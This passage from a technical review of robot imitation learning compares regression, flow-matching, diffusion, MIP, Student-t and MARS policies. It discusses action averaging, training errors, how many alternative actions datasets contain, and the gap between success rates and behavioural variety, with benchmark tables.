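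In the running example, if demonstrators go left nine times out of ten, a perfectly trained first pass returns the mean, 0.8. The second pass receives 0.72, which is far more likely to be a noisy copy of +1 than of −1, and returns almost exactly +1, so the policy turns an average into a real action. But MIP still averages the actions when the alternatives are equally common. The first pass then returns 0, the second receives 0 and also returns 0, and the robot hits the box.

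It nevertheless matched nine-step flow on most benchmarks. Variants tested on Tool-Hang, averaged over three networks, show which parts are needed:

| Variant | Success rate |
|---|---|
| MIP | 0.80 |
| No noise in the second pass | 0.54 |
| First pass not trained to predict the action | 0.42 |
| One pass, with random noise as an input | 0.54 |

The last variant receives independent noise and trains with squared loss. As expected, it did no better than ordinary regression.

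Pan and colleagues think the second pass keeps actions close to those people demonstrated, a property they call manifold adherence. The noise matters because the first prediction is never perfect, and training on noisy copies teaches the network to correct such errors. To measure adherence, they disturbed the robot's state, found the most similar training states and calculated the distance from the predicted action to the closest linear combination of the actions recorded in those states. This distance was smaller for flow and MIP than for regression.

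Ordinary prediction error did not reveal this advantage. For one transformer trained with flow matching, going from one step to nine raised success on Tool-Hang from 6% to 68%, while the squared error on held-out demonstrations barely changed, from 0.093 to 0.089. A robot that makes small mistakes soon reaches situations that no demonstration covers, so held-out demonstrations do not test how it acts there. Pan and colleagues say they do not know why repeated computation improves adherence, and their analysis of a linear model failed to explain it.

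MIP also outperformed diffusion on a physical two-armed robot. *JEPA Policy* (2026) reports success rates over five tasks of 54.7% for MIP, 31.8% for diffusion with 16 steps and 18.7% for diffusion with 100 steps. The paper's own method, which also avoids diffusion, reached 66.9%. Speed may explain part of the gap, because MIP typically took 28 milliseconds per prediction, while the diffusion policies took 79 and 316 milliseconds and had to skip actions that were already out of date. The paper reports no result for an ordinary regression policy, so the comparison does not show how much MIP's second pass contributed.

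### Large errors during training

In *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning*, Zhou, You and colleagues (2026) also found that averaging a flow policy's actions does little harm in large pretrained robot models. But they argue that Pan and colleagues' measure of adherence, taken in unfamiliar states, cannot distinguish a policy that stays near demonstrated actions from one that generalises better.

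Their explanation is that the gradient of squared loss is proportional to the prediction error, so a few records with large errors can dominate training and leave the rest poorly fitted. In robot data, the typical error varies between situations, for example between reaching for a hole and inserting a part into it. Very large errors are also more common than a normal distribution predicts, even after correcting for these differences.

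Flow matching is less exposed to this because the network sees a noisy copy of the action. If the copy is ta + (1 − t)z, simply dividing it by t gives a guess for a. The resulting error in the velocity a − z is

(ta + (1 − t)z)/t − (a − z) = z/t,

which is normally distributed however unusual the action is. When t is near 1 and the copy contains little noise, the errors are small and no record dominates. Zhou and colleagues' gradient measurements agree with this. At high noise levels, flow matching concentrated on the difficult records much as squared loss did, but at low noise levels it spread its attention more evenly.

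Their remedy keeps a single pass and changes the loss. The network predicts an action and a typical error size, and the loss is the negative log-likelihood of a Student-t distribution, which allows for more extreme errors than a normal distribution does. Relative to a Gaussian with the same scale, each record's gradient has the weight

(c + 1) / (c + e),

where e is the squared error relative to the predicted scale, averaged over the action's components, and c is a constant. With c = 1, a record with e = 1 has weight 1, and one with e = 9 has weight 0.2.

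The table gives success rates on nine RoboMimic tasks, averaged over the last ten saved versions of each policy:

| Network | Diffusion | Squared loss | Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 84.7% | 72.3% | 85.6% |
| Transformer | 84.1% | 74.6% | 82.9% |

On RoboCasa-GR1, a harder benchmark, the Student-t policy scored 33.5% when its action network started from random weights, compared with 14.0% for flow and 5.8% for squared loss.

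This is good evidence that a policy can match diffusion with one prediction per observation. That prediction may not be the mean, however, because the centre of a fitted Student-t distribution can be elsewhere. For two exact, equally likely actions and c below 1, the loss is lower at either action than at their average. Student-t training may therefore help partly by leading the policy to choose one of several actions.

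### Tasks with real alternatives

Regression does fail when the data meet the conditions of the averaging argument. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) built four navigation tasks with between 2 and 16 routes. The policy had to produce 60 steps from one image, with no further observations. A deterministic policy followed the average route and scored zero on all four tasks. Regression also scored zero on a surgical robot that could grasp tissue in two ways.

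They then clustered the next 30 actions taken from nearby states to estimate how many distinct actions existing data sets contain for similar situations. On the navigation tasks, where the true number is known, a 60-action version recovered it almost exactly.

| Data set | Estimated alternatives per situation |
|---|---|
| Push-T | 1.01 |
| LIBERO | 1.03 |
| Meta-World | 1.07 |
| Block Push | 1.16 |
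| Kitchen | 1.23 |
| Tissue grasping | 2.27 |

Regression remained competitive on the five simulated benchmarks, which supports Pan and colleagues' sparse-data explanation. But the estimates of how many options a robot has are averages over all situations. If a robot had two options in one situation out of a hundred and one in every other, the average would be only 1.01, even if every run passed through that situation. The success rates are therefore better evidence than the averages are that such situations rarely cause failures in these benchmarks.

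Jia, An and colleagues (2026), in *MARS Policy*, tried to use randomness only at such junctions. Their flow policy starts from a mixture,

(1 − w) · recent actions + w · noise,

where a small network chooses w between 0 and 1 for each component of the action. With w near 0, the policy is almost deterministic and needs only one step. With w near 1, it is an ordinary flow policy with up to ten steps. Left alone, training would push w towards 0, since recent actions are a better guide to the next ones than noise is. An extra loss prevents this by requiring the starting points to vary at least as much as the actions that followed similar histories in the demonstrations.

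In a navigation task with four passages, MARS used all four. A deterministic policy that always started from recent actions often got stuck near an obstacle, and when it succeeded, it used only one passage. This policy was a flow model with an added reconstruction loss, so the comparison is not a direct test of ordinary regression. A separate experiment shows the effect of that loss more directly. In 100 runs, a standard flow policy used the four passages 20, 24, 29 and 24 times. With an added absolute-error reconstruction loss, the counts were 10, 36, 40 and 4. Such losses also reduced variety in adversarial training.

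Jia and colleagues report that MARS had a 16.67% higher average success rate than flow matching on four physical tasks with two valid strategies each, and that it took about 5 milliseconds per prediction instead of 28. Each policy had only 10 or 20 trials per task, so one trial changes a task's success rate by 10 or 5 percentage points. MARS also learned faster than the deterministic policy on some tasks with only one strategy. On a cube-stacking task, it reached 98% success after 100 passes through the data, compared with 86% for the deterministic policy. Noise can therefore help training even when a task has only one strategy, as Pan and colleagues also found.

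### What success rates reward

A success rate measures how often the robot finishes the task, so if both sides of a box are open, a policy that always goes left scores as well as one that uses both sides equally. In the tissue-grasping test, one generative policy collapsed to a single grasp during training and still succeeded 85% of the time. In the two navigation tasks with 16 routes, generative policies found nearly all the routes but completed only 37 to 52% of their runs, because many of their paths were invalid mixtures of neighbouring routes.

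Jia and colleagues therefore measured variety separately. They took the share of successful runs that used the less common of two strategies and doubled it, so an even split scores 1 and a policy that always does the same thing scores 0. In a task where the robot could grasp a cup by its rim or handle, the ordinary flow policy lost most of its variety when it was trained on only 50 demonstrations or for too long, even though its training objective was generative.

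Variety is useful when the robot's circumstances change. Datres and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that can reach the same point with different joint angles. A policy that has learned only one of these positions has no alternative if an obstacle blocks it. Standard benchmarks do not test this unless they block the usual solution. Pan and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for large-scale pretraining or for policies that continue to learn by trial and error, which involves trying different actions.
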